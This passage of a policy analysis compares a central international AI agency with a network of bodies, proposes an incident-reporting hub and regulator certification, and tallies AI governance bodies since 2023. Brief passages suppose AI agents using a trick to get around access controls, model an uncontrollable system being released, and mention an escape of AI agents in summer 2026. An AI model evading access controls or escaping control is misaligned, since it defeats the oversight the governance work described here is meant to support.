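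Cihon and colleagues still think a well-designed agency could be beneficial if it covered a coherent set of issues, but they warn that a poor one could be worse than fragmentation. An ineffective agency could block a better one, and a public failure could discredit later proposals. Giving every task to one body also puts them all at risk at once, whereas a network fails completely only if all its parts do. Reform may be difficult too. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled in the 1990s to change who took part and how it made rules. Debre and Dijkstra's finding that governments are less likely to replace strong organizations supports this worry about reform.

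The comparison still depends on what the network would have become without the agency. Replacing the network with a mediocre agency is a loss if the network was improving, but not if it wasn't. Cihon and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whether the separate bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps. They also suggest designing any agency with scheduled renegotiation, expiry dates or parts that governments can add later.

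### Arguments for a stronger network

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick are more confident that a network suits AI. Their Carnegie Endowment paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI governance has to make progress on several subjects at once, with different participants for each. Military uses and access for poorer countries, for example, do not need the same members. Separate bodies can also begin with nonbinding agreements while a treaty is out of reach. Klein and Patrick accept that nobody would be in charge of closing gaps and that rivals could set up competing institutions.

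Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, call consolidation "premature and ill-suited" to a fast-changing technology. They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. They argue that duplicated efforts would serve as experiments, some of which would succeed and others fail. They admit that the internet also spread harmful material quickly and that engineers had to add security later.

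Roberts and colleagues still call the present network "weak" because its parts mostly work in isolation. By March 2023, fewer than a quarter of the countries that had adopted UNESCO's AI recommendation had worked with UNESCO to implement it. Roberts and colleagues want shared goals, better exchange of information and ways to settle conflicts between institutions. The OECD could supply expert analysis at the G20's request, as it has done on international tax.

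Keohane and Victor likewise set conditions for a regime complex, including coherence, effectiveness and accountability. The climate arrangements are the main precedent for governing AI through a network, but a summary of Keohane and Victor's work by Harvard's Belfer Center reports that the arrangements were not meeting these conditions.

### A shared incident-reporting hub

Incident reporting is one task that governments could centralize, and the network does it badly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Where duties exist, each company or public body reports only on what it controls. None of the twenty has created a body to combine the reports, so nobody is responsible for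 noticing when models from several companies fail in the same way.

A hub could do that job while governments kept their legal powers. The division of work might look like this:

| Task | Central hub | National governments |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Maintains a common reporting form and list of incident types | Decide who must report |
| Collection | Receives reports from national authorities | Receive reports from companies and protect trade secrets |
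| Analysis | Looks for shared causes across companies and countries | Investigate individual incidents |
| Response | Warns members and proposes joint action | Decide whether to restrict a model |
| Penalties | None | Apply their own laws |

Suppose companies in three countries each find an AI agent using the same trick to get around access controls. Nobody is hurt, and each company thinks its case is minor. The three national authorities send reports to the hub, where analysts recognize the common cause and warn every member. Regulators in other countries then ask their companies to check for it. The members have learned something that none of them could have learned alone, without the hub inspecting or ordering anything.

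This works only if companies must report such cases. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built eight tests for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tried them on ten real or partly constructed cases. By these tests, five cases needed international coordination and two needed an alert. The tests filtered out the other three.

Gomez and colleagues also found that the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. That is too late if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because the developer may never see what the thief does with them. They propose that such events trigger an immediate response. The WHO's health regulations work this way for smallpox, requiring countries to report even a single case. For smaller incidents, Gomez and colleagues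 borrow a rule from EU financial regulation, under which firms assess computer failures with the same cause together.

Parts of a hub already exist. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident and lets countries respond under their own laws. But according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gaps in scope and reliability make the existing databases, including the OECD's, better for public accountability than for government use.

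Getting companies to report candidly will be harder than agreeing on a form. The people running the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, had hoped many organizations would share their records. According to a 2026 note on its website, this has not happened as hoped after eight years, partly because companies fear that admitting harm will expose them to lawsuits.

Aviation offers a partial solution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator, so people can report a mistake without going directly to the office that might punish them. An AI hub could also separate reporting from enforcement, although national law would have to limit the use of its reports in court.

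The hub would need a small permanent staff, a secure database and a data-sharing agreement, but not a general agency or the power to inspect anyone. The OECD could host it, or governments could set up a separate office. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated organization along these lines for the AI industry, modeled on the centers other industries use to share information about security threats. The US–China incident channel could stay separate and pass on warnings when both governments agreed.

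A hub that relied on company reports would still miss some dangers. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado note that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state-run influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

### Certifying national regulators

A hub can warn a careless government but cannot put pressure on it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to apply pressure while leaving national governments to regulate companies. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. It would not certify companies or individual models, and countries would not certify one another.

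Countries would meet the certification standards to keep trading, as they meet ICAO's standards to keep access to airspace. Participating states would ban imports of products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The organization would therefore not need special treaty powers.

National regulators would carry out most of the oversight. Under one version of the standards, they would license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. They would also license data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and the companies that train large models. Foreign inspectors would not normally deal with companies, so states with leading developers would have less reason to fear that their secrets would leak. Countries without the skills to monitor companies could ask the organization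 to do it for them.

International agreements often go unenforced because punishing a violator is a burden each member would rather leave to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a country that stopped enforcing them would risk losing its own certificate. But if one very large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could break down.

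Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the regime and that trade pressure would bring in the rest. Such pressure would probably work on a small country that wanted chips, but less well on the United States or China, because many countries would hurt themselves by refusing American or Chinese AI products. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, and the proposal excludes military AI.

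### The least careful member

The most serious objection to relying on a network is that a single uncontrolled system could harm everyone, including countries that regulated well, so the protection a network offers would be limited by its least careful member.

As a hypothetical example, suppose ten countries have advanced AI developers. In nine of them the yearly chance of releasing an uncontrollable system is 0.1%, and in the tenth it is 5%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one release in a given year is 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.95, or about 5.9%. Halving the risk in all nine safer countries would lower the total only to 5.4%, while halving it in the tenth would lower it to 3.4%.

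Climate change differs from AI because cutting a ton of carbon dioxide helps equally wherever it happens, so a club of willing countries can achieve something even if others refuse to join. The comparison with the internet has a similar weakness, because backups help when one governing body fails but not after a dangerous system has escaped.

Defenders of the network can reply that an agency would not remove the problem, since a careless state could refuse to join or could shut inspectors out, as Iran's case shows, and that few countries can build the most advanced models. Roberts and colleagues think an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. Such an agreement would be much easier to reach than a universal treaty, but it might not be enough for long. Trager and colleagues expect the necessary knowledge to spread, and the computing power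 needed for a given ability keeps falling.

The objection is therefore stronger for some tasks than others. An incident hub or a common testing method is useful even if several countries stay out. But preventing the release of an uncontrollable system requires verification and some means of enforcement in every country able to build one. A permanent body with a treaty mandate to verify and enforce would already be close to a central agency.

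## Whether AI governance bodies have merged or multiplied since 2023

If the network were slowly turning into an agency, some of its bodies should by now have merged or handed work to a common office. In *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights and technology, counted more than 50 active international AI initiatives. It thought some would probably consolidate as people ran short of time and money.

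Governance bodies can reduce overlap by merging or by aligning their rules. A merger puts two bodies under one governing board, with one staff and one budget. Bodies that align their rules stay separate but use the same definitions or accept each other's results. Only a merger moves tasks and authority to one place. Alignment can make a later merger easier or remove the need for one.

### The count

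The list below covers January 2023 to 5 December 2026. It includes a body or recurring process if AI is its main subject, governments or an intergovernmental organization run it, and either it has started work or its founding governments have agreed to set it up. It counts a larger body and its parts as one entry. It excludes declarations, national institutes, proposals, and treaties not yet in force.

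| Date | Body or process | Change | Members or participants | Task | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Summits on military AI (REAIM) | New | 85 countries at a recent summit | Voluntary norms for armed forces | Host's officials |
| May 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process | New | G7, plus a Friends Group of 66 | Code of conduct, company reports | OECD staff handle the reports |
| Oct 2023 | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | New | Invited experts | Proposals for the UN's role | UN support staff |
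| Nov 2023 | AI summits | New | Varies with the host | Declarations and company promises | Host's officials |
| July 2024 | Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the OECD's AI work | Merger | 46 countries and the EU | Policy analysis, practical tools | OECD secretariat |
| Sept 2024 | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Ended with its final report | | | |
| Nov 2024 | The Network | New | Nine countries and the EU | Testing methods | Members' own staff |
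| Feb 2025 | AI summits | New name: "Safety" became "Action", then "Impact" | | | |
| Aug 2025 | UN scientific panel | New | 40 experts | Assessing evidence | Not known |
| Aug 2025 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | New | Open to all UN members | Yearly discussion | UN officials |
| Dec 2025 | The Network | New name, without "safety" | | | |
| Sept 2026 | US–China incident channel | New | Two | Exchanges about AI incidents | Not known |

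In total, eight new bodies formed, two merged into one, two changed their names and one closed, for a net increase of six.

The total depends on some debatable choices, though new bodies outnumber mergers under any of the rules considered here. A single UN resolution created both the panel and the Dialogue, and the US–China channel is so far mainly an agreement to set one up. Counting the UN pair as one body and leaving out the channel would reduce the net increase to four. A looser rule would raise it. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would qualify if other governments agreed to found it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two ideas that Guterres announced in July 2026 and that might also qualify, a Global Fund for AI and a network for training and expertise.

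Larger inventories also suggest that AI governance bodies have multiplied. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that coded more than a hundred AI institutions, twice the 2023 figure from Global Partners Digital. But the two counts used different rules, so they don't show that the number doubled.

The number of bodies has grown partly because the early ones left most countries out. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7's seven members belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none. Interest in AI was also spreading. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five four years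 earlier.

Another reason is that governments preferred arrangements that cost little, such as a forum that meets for two days a year, which is much easier to approve than a large new institution. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body, writes that at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future there was no appetite for an ambitious new structure, "and even less money".

The new bodies have limited formal structure. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored fifteen AI bodies and instruments out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. GPAI and the OECD Principles, both older than 2023, got four. The Network, the Hiroshima Process and the two UN bodies (scored together) got three, and the first AI summits got two. The scores measure formal design more than activity,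 so the Council of Europe's AI convention also got four, although it is not yet in force.

### How GPAI joined the OECD

According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began as a Canadian and French plan for an International Panel on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States stayed out at first, then joined as a founding member in 2020, partly to shape it and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. "Panel" became "Partnership" because the first Trump administration wanted no association with climate change.

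The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) started with 15 members and had 29 four years later, but it had three weaknesses. First, centers in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control. Second, governments found it nearly impossible to fund another government's center, and GPAI had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small or voluntary, so staff came and went. Third, its purpose was unclear. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that GPAI should only produce practical tools. The OECD was also producing such tools, along with a widely used definition of AI.

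The OECD had housed GPAI's secretariat from the start under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. A concept note for GPAI's members shows that the end of this agreement forced a decision (GPAI, 2024). Talks on a replacement failed, and members obtained a six-month extension to 30 June 2024. A working group of 18 members met five times and proposed either keeping the same structure with a secretariat outside the OECD or forming a joint partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name. GPAI's executive council chose the partnership in March and approved the details on 26 June, after which ministers had two days to object. The OECD (2024) announced the partnership, which had 44 member countries, in New Delhi in early July.

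The merger solved the funding problem, since most of the secretariat's money now comes from the OECD's core budget. Members that don't pay into that budget owe €20,000 a year, whereas contributions to the old GPAI secretariat were €54,000. The merger also replaced two overlapping secretariats with one and combined their two groups of outside experts into one, which has more than 500 people according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Countries outside the OECD, such as India, Brazil and Senegal, gained an equal say in the joint work.

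GPAI gave up its independence in return. It follows OECD rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's. The Montreal and Paris centers, which used to oversee the substance of its work, now sit with a third center in Tokyo on a steering group that makes no decisions. The centers attend meetings of the main decision-making body only as observers. Their governments still fund them, and the Tokyo center has stayed active, as the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025) shows.

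The partnership grew from 29 members to 44 mostly by adding OECD countries that had not been in GPAI. It has since added only two more. New members must adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation, show that they promote AI grounded in human rights, and get the consent of all existing members.

GPAI also lost its original purpose, since nobody now expects it to become an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments merged two bodies, then thirteen months later created a UN scientific panel to do what GPAI was first meant to do.

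GPAI and the OECD already shared an office before their merger, as the telegraph and radio unions did before theirs, which gives some support for the view that a networked regime could centralize gradually. But the merger transferred little power. Neither side could bind or inspect anyone beforehand, and the combined partnership can't either. *A new institution for governing AI?* estimates that any new international AI body would need $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is small by the IAEA's standards, but GPAI's members still chose an existing host.

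### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss international cooperation, share lessons and hold open discussions on AI governance, with an emphasis on development and digital divides (Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). It has no power to negotiate rules, and it meets once a year for up to two days.

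The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw four areas of emerging agreement. Three concerned AI's promise for development, unequal access to computing power and skills, and human rights, especially the protection of children. The fourth was that nobody can govern AI alone, so the UN should help existing initiatives complement one another (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), though the co-chairs did not suggest merging any of them.

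The next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The Dialogue overlaps with existing UN work. A year earlier, in July 2025, the ITU, a UN agency, held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva. Fifty-three UN entities helped organize it, and participants came from around 170 countries (ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025)). The Internet Governance Forum, another UN body, also discusses AI. In May 2026, a European meeting proposed that the Forum's advisory group and the UN scientific panel appoint non-voting liaisons to each other, which would link the two bodies without merging them (DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026)).

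### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

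The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain. Even if four of the signatories ratified this month, the convention would not take effect until April 2027. The Chernobyl notification convention, which imposed much narrower duties, took one month to take effect.

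The convention is an example of alignment by treaty, in which the parties share goals but keep their own laws and regulators. Its principles bind public authorities directly, but each party chooses how to deal with private companies. The EU declared that it would use its existing AI Act. Norway will apply the convention's main principles and duties to companies, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

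### The Hiroshima Process and its reports

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has grown by adding supporters. Its Friends Group, for governments that back the principles and code of conduct, grew from about 49 members at its launch in May 2024 (Digital Watch, *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*) to 66 by March 2026, along with 38 partner organizations (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026). The action plan from the second in-person meeting is voluntary.

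The reporting framework matters more for centralization. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether companies follow the code, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a standard set of questions about how companies manage risks. The first round produced 25 reports, which the OECD published and analyzed (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). A second version, from May 2026, has separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or use AI in their work. More than 50 organizations promised to report under it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and a preparatory school (OECD (2026)).

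The doubling has limited significance because the OECD simplified the form to attract smaller organizations. Reports from fifty users of AI would provide less information about frontier risk than reports from the five or six leading developers. Companies also describe their own practices, and no inspector checks their answers. Still, the G7 gave the task to an existing office instead of creating a new one.

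### Standards

ISO and IEC have shared a single AI committee since 2017, so part of the standards work was centralized before the current bodies appeared. In December 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations should manage their AI systems, and auditors can certify organizations against it. The ITU also writes AI standards, many of them for telecommunications networks. The three organizations have had a partnership to coordinate their work since 2001, but each keeps its own members and procedures.

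*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among officials and experts in April 2026. Participants said standards help consolidate governance because many organizations can adopt one text rather than write dozens. They also wanted "maps" between frameworks. For example, a company that follows the American NIST risk framework could use a map to see which parts of ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7 code it already satisfies.

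Standards can also centralize influence without a treaty or a vote. Some participants warned that the standards Europe is writing for its AI Act may become the global norm even though outsiders find it hard to influence them. They also warned that small organizations find it hard to enter ISO. Private standards for connecting AI agents to other software are developing faster than European or ISO standards, and companies disclose little about how they write them.

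### Where overlap is falling

Taking each task separately shows that methods and rules are moving closer together more often than organizations are.

| Task | Number of bodies | Rules and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Policy analysis | Falling: GPAI joined the OECD | The OECD Principles are a common base |
| Voluntary company reports | One main form, which the OECD runs | Separate from what EU and Californian law require |
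| Evaluation methods | Rising: the Paris signatories plan a framework alongside the Network's work | Closer: the Network has agreed basic guidance |
| Incident reporting | Rising, with the US–China channel | A common OECD form exists, but definitions differ |
| Political discussion | Rising | Little change |
| Military AI | Summits and UN talks continue in parallel | Support for the summits' texts has fallen |

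Incident reporting is the clearest disappointment. The OECD's common criteria have existed since 2025, yet the participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion were still asking a year later for shared terms, including a way to tell a near miss from a failure. They also disagreed that everything should converge. One participant distinguished computer systems, which have to exchange data in the same format, from national laws, which only need to be compatible. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) makes a similar case, noting that the EU uses legal duties against bias while Southeast Asian countries use voluntary standards.

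Even voluntary documents on military AI are losing support. About 60 of 100 countries endorsed the one from the 2024 summit in Seoul, according to GZERO Media (2024). Only 35 of 85 endorsed the one from a later summit, and neither the United States nor China was among them (Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*).

The bodies would also be hard to merge because they disagree about who may join. Guey and colleagues found that bodies that admit only countries with shared values focus on rights and safety, while those open to every state give more weight to development and sovereignty. Merging the Network with a UN body, for instance, would mean deciding whether China gets a vote on testing methods. GPAI and the OECD avoided this problem because all their members had already accepted the same principles.

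### What the pattern supports

The record best fits the fourth view, in which the network survives and a few tasks move to a common office. The OECD now fills that role for policy analysis and voluntary reporting, and it has a ready-made form for reporting incidents. The record also partly supports the gradual-growth view, but the growth did not happen where that view's supporters expected. The OECD gained tasks, while the Network, which does the testing, gained no permanent staff. China belongs to neither body, and none of the OECD's new work involves verification.

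The number of AI governance bodies has grown since 2023, as pessimists about later centralization expected, but most of the new ones are too insubstantial to show that fragmentation is locked in. The view that a crisis could bring about centralization has hardly been tested, because the escape of AI agents in summer 2026 was far less serious than the world wars and Hiroshima, which Chesterman cites as the origins of today's institutions.

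Less than four years of data is too little to tell whether the fragmentation is permanent. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 40 of 561 international organizations ended by merging or being absorbed. If those organizations lasted 30 years on average (an assumption for illustration), that is one merger for every 420 years of organizational life. The eight new AI bodies have existed for about 16 years combined, so it is too early to expect a merger among them, even if AI governance is on its way to consolidation. A young field will nearly always create more bodies than it combines.

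The list probably misses some closures too, because governments announce new forums but let old ones lapse quietly. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, but the effort stalled (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). The talks never became a recurring process, so the table doesn't count them as a creation or a closure.

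The expiry of an arrangement is more informative than the number of bodies, because governments then have to choose whether to renew, merge or close it. GPAI merged within days of its hosting agreement ending. The UN resolution sets locations for the Dialogue only for 2026 and 2027. In 2027, UN members are also due to review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue and the panel. They could use that review to combine the UN's own overlapping AI forums, which would be much easier than merging the UN's work with the Network's.

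## Whether scientific assessment bodies turn into regulators

Governments can use the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact to change the UN's scientific panel on AI as well as its forums. If such panels tended to become regulators, an agency would seem more likely to emerge gradually than the record since 2023 suggests.

Governments that take an assessment body's work seriously can respond in three ways. They can turn it into a regulator by giving it the power to make rules. More often, they write a treaty, set up a separate organization to run it, and keep the assessment body as an adviser. They can also take the advice without making new rules.

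### The environmental and fisheries record

| Assessment body | Began | What governments did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) | 1902 | Signed North Atlantic fisheries treaties in 1946 and 1959 | Separate treaties |
| International Fisheries Commission, for Pacific halibut | 1924 | Gave it power to regulate in a new treaty of 1930 | Conversion |
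| EMEP, which monitors air pollution across Europe | 1977 | Signed a convention in 1979 and emission limits from 1985 | Separate treaty |
| International ozone assessments | 1977 | Signed the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987 | Separate treaty |
| IPCC | 1988 | Signed the climate convention in 1992 | Separate treaty |
| IPBES, the biodiversity panel | 2012 | Agreed political targets in 2022 under a treaty from 1992 | Advice only |

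Ozone is the most successful case. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention, governments promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. A large international assessment followed in early 1986, and in September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century.

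The Montreal Protocol requires its member states to review its limits against the latest evidence at least every four years. The panels that supply this evidence cannot change a limit, but the member states can tighten an existing one for everybody by a qualified majority. A scientific finding can therefore become a legal duty without a new round of ratifications. In 1990 the member states decided to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000.

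EMEP began monitoring air pollution two years before Europe's air pollution convention made its role permanent. A 1984 protocol required governments to fund it regularly. In the first sulfur agreement, in 1985, each country promised the same 30% cut. By 1994 negotiators were setting a different target for each country, using models of where pollution fell and how much the soil and lakes there could absorb. The scientists had become indispensable to the bargaining, but governments still decided the targets.

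The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and the UN General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December. The panel has come closest to making rules through its methods for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required countries to use methods that the IPCC had accepted and the treaty's members had agreed on. The methods became legally binding only because governments chose to make them so.

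ICES has advised governments for 124 years without becoming a regulator. European ministers have often set catch limits above the ones its scientists advised.

The one clear case of a scientific body becoming a regulator is the halibut commission. Under the *1923 Convention for the Preservation of the Halibut Fishery*, Canada and the United States closed their Pacific fishery from 16 November to 15 February each year and set up the commission to study the fish. It could recommend a different closed season, but only after three winters.

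Halibut stocks kept falling, and the commission drafted regulations that it had no power to put into effect, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Halibut Treaty*. The commission's research convinced the two governments, and on 9 May 1930 they signed a new treaty that let the commission regulate the fishery. At the end of that year, the commissioners set out their research and its implications for regulation in *Investigations of the International Fisheries Commission to December 1930* (Babcock, Found and colleagues, 1930). By the encyclopedia's figures, the fishery grew from a low of 21 million pounds in 1930 to a catch of 71.5 million pounds in 1959.

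This was the same body with new powers. A later *Convention For The Preservation Of The Halibut Fishery* expressly continued the 1923 commission, which is now called the IPHC. According to the IPHC's own account, *The Commission*, governments have revised the treaty several times to extend its authority.

A treaty on sockeye salmon in the Fraser River set up a commission that would study the salmon first and regulate later. The US Senate approved the treaty on condition that the commission study two full cycles of the salmon run, or eight years, before regulating. The commission began work in 1937 and issued its first regulations in 1946.

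Both bodies did become regulators, but neither began as an independent panel. Governments appointed the commissioners and paid for the work under a treaty from the beginning. Only two countries had to agree, and the fish stocks they shared were declining. They also kept a good deal of control, since they had to approve the halibut commission's regulations and each enforced them in its own waters. No worldwide panel of independent scientists seems to have become a regulator.

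The table leaves out many assessments that people have forgotten because little came of them. In 2008, for instance, several hundred experts completed a global assessment of agricultural science backed by the World Bank and UN agencies. The United States, Canada and Australia did not fully endorse it, and no treaty followed. So the four separate treaties in the table don't mean that assessments usually lead to treaties.

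### How scientists influence rules without making them

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, attributed experts' influence on treaties to what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of recognized specialists who share certain values, a view of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. He argued in a 1992 article that officials facing a complicated problem often don't know what their country's interests are, and turn to such specialists to find out. If specialists in different countries agree, rival governments hear the same account from people they trust.

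Haas had earlier studied pollution in the Mediterranean, where governments tended to support a joint clean-up more strongly once marine scientists had established themselves in their ministries. On this account, scientists don't need to make rules themselves, because they persuade the officials who do.

Scientific agreement is not enough to produce strong international rules. American companies had faced a US ban on most CFC spray cans since 1978 and preferred worldwide limits to further domestic ones. DuPont, the largest producer, expected that it could sell substitutes. Climate scientists have agreed on the basic facts for decades, but climate rules are much weaker than those on CFCs because cutting emissions costs more and the costs fall unevenly.

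Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and David Cash led a research project on why governments use some assessments and ignore others. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), they and Nancy Dickson concluded that an audience has to find an assessment credible, relevant and legitimate to use it. Readers find an assessment credible if they believe its findings, relevant if it addresses decisions they face in time to help, and legitimate if they think the process treated their country's concerns fairly. These judgments vary by audience, so a report that convinces officials in Washington may not convince officials in Delhi if no Indian scientist helped write it.

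A scientific assessment body that gained the power to regulate would risk its credibility. If a finding automatically triggers a rule, those the rule would burden have a reason to fight the finding and to get their own people onto the panel. Governments would demand a say over the text, and authors might soften a conclusion to keep the resulting rule acceptable. Readers could then no longer tell whether a conclusion reflected the evidence or a political compromise.

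Medicines regulators show that this danger can be managed, since they judge evidence and make binding decisions, and most people still accept their findings. But they work under national laws and courts that can correct them, and an international panel has no equivalent above it. The halibut commission had another advantage, because fishers could check its science against their own catches.

### The two assessments of AI

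AI has two international assessments, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, helps lead both. The International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and followed the model of the IPCC, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal*. It covers only general-purpose AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with Britain's AI Security Institute as the secretariat.

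Participating governments name representatives to advise on the International AI Safety Report. Germany's is Antonio Krüger, who heads a national AI research center (DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026)). When officials discussed the second edition in Delhi, Bengio said a notable change since the first was the rise of agents that can work alone for extended periods (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026)).

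The UN panel has a much wider remit, covering the opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must write an annual report for the Global Dialogue and may issue briefs on subjects it chooses, but it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, no more than two of any nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity, and on 3 March 2026 they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

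The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States, and China and Russia voted in favor (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)).

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
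| Who chooses the experts | Governments nominate; an elected bureau selects | The chair selects writers; governments name advisers | Secretary-General proposes; General Assembly appoints |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers | The panel's members |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |
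| Support staff | Its own secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute | UN technology office, with ITU and UNESCO staff |

Governments have far less control over the UN's scientific panel on AI than over the IPCC. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of 40 member states alongside the experts, but the final design has none. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the argument behind this choice in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In Oweke's account, the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. The panel therefore writes its own procedures.

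Independence should make the UN panel more credible and faster, but it weakens the panel's link to a treaty. A government that has approved an IPCC summary can hardly reject its findings in negotiations the next year. No government has approved anything the UN panel has written, so any government can ignore the panel's findings with little consequence.

### The Preliminary Report and the brief on agents

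The panel released its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, jobs, human rights and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

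Critics quickly questioned whether the panel had earned trust. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* points out that the report names donors without giving amounts or conditions, and doesn't list members' own interests. The report also says that no member endorses every point but doesn't show where they disagree, although documenting disagreement is part of the panel's job. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged close links between the panel and donors who had financed companies it assessed. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but outsiders cannot check these declarations because they aren't public.

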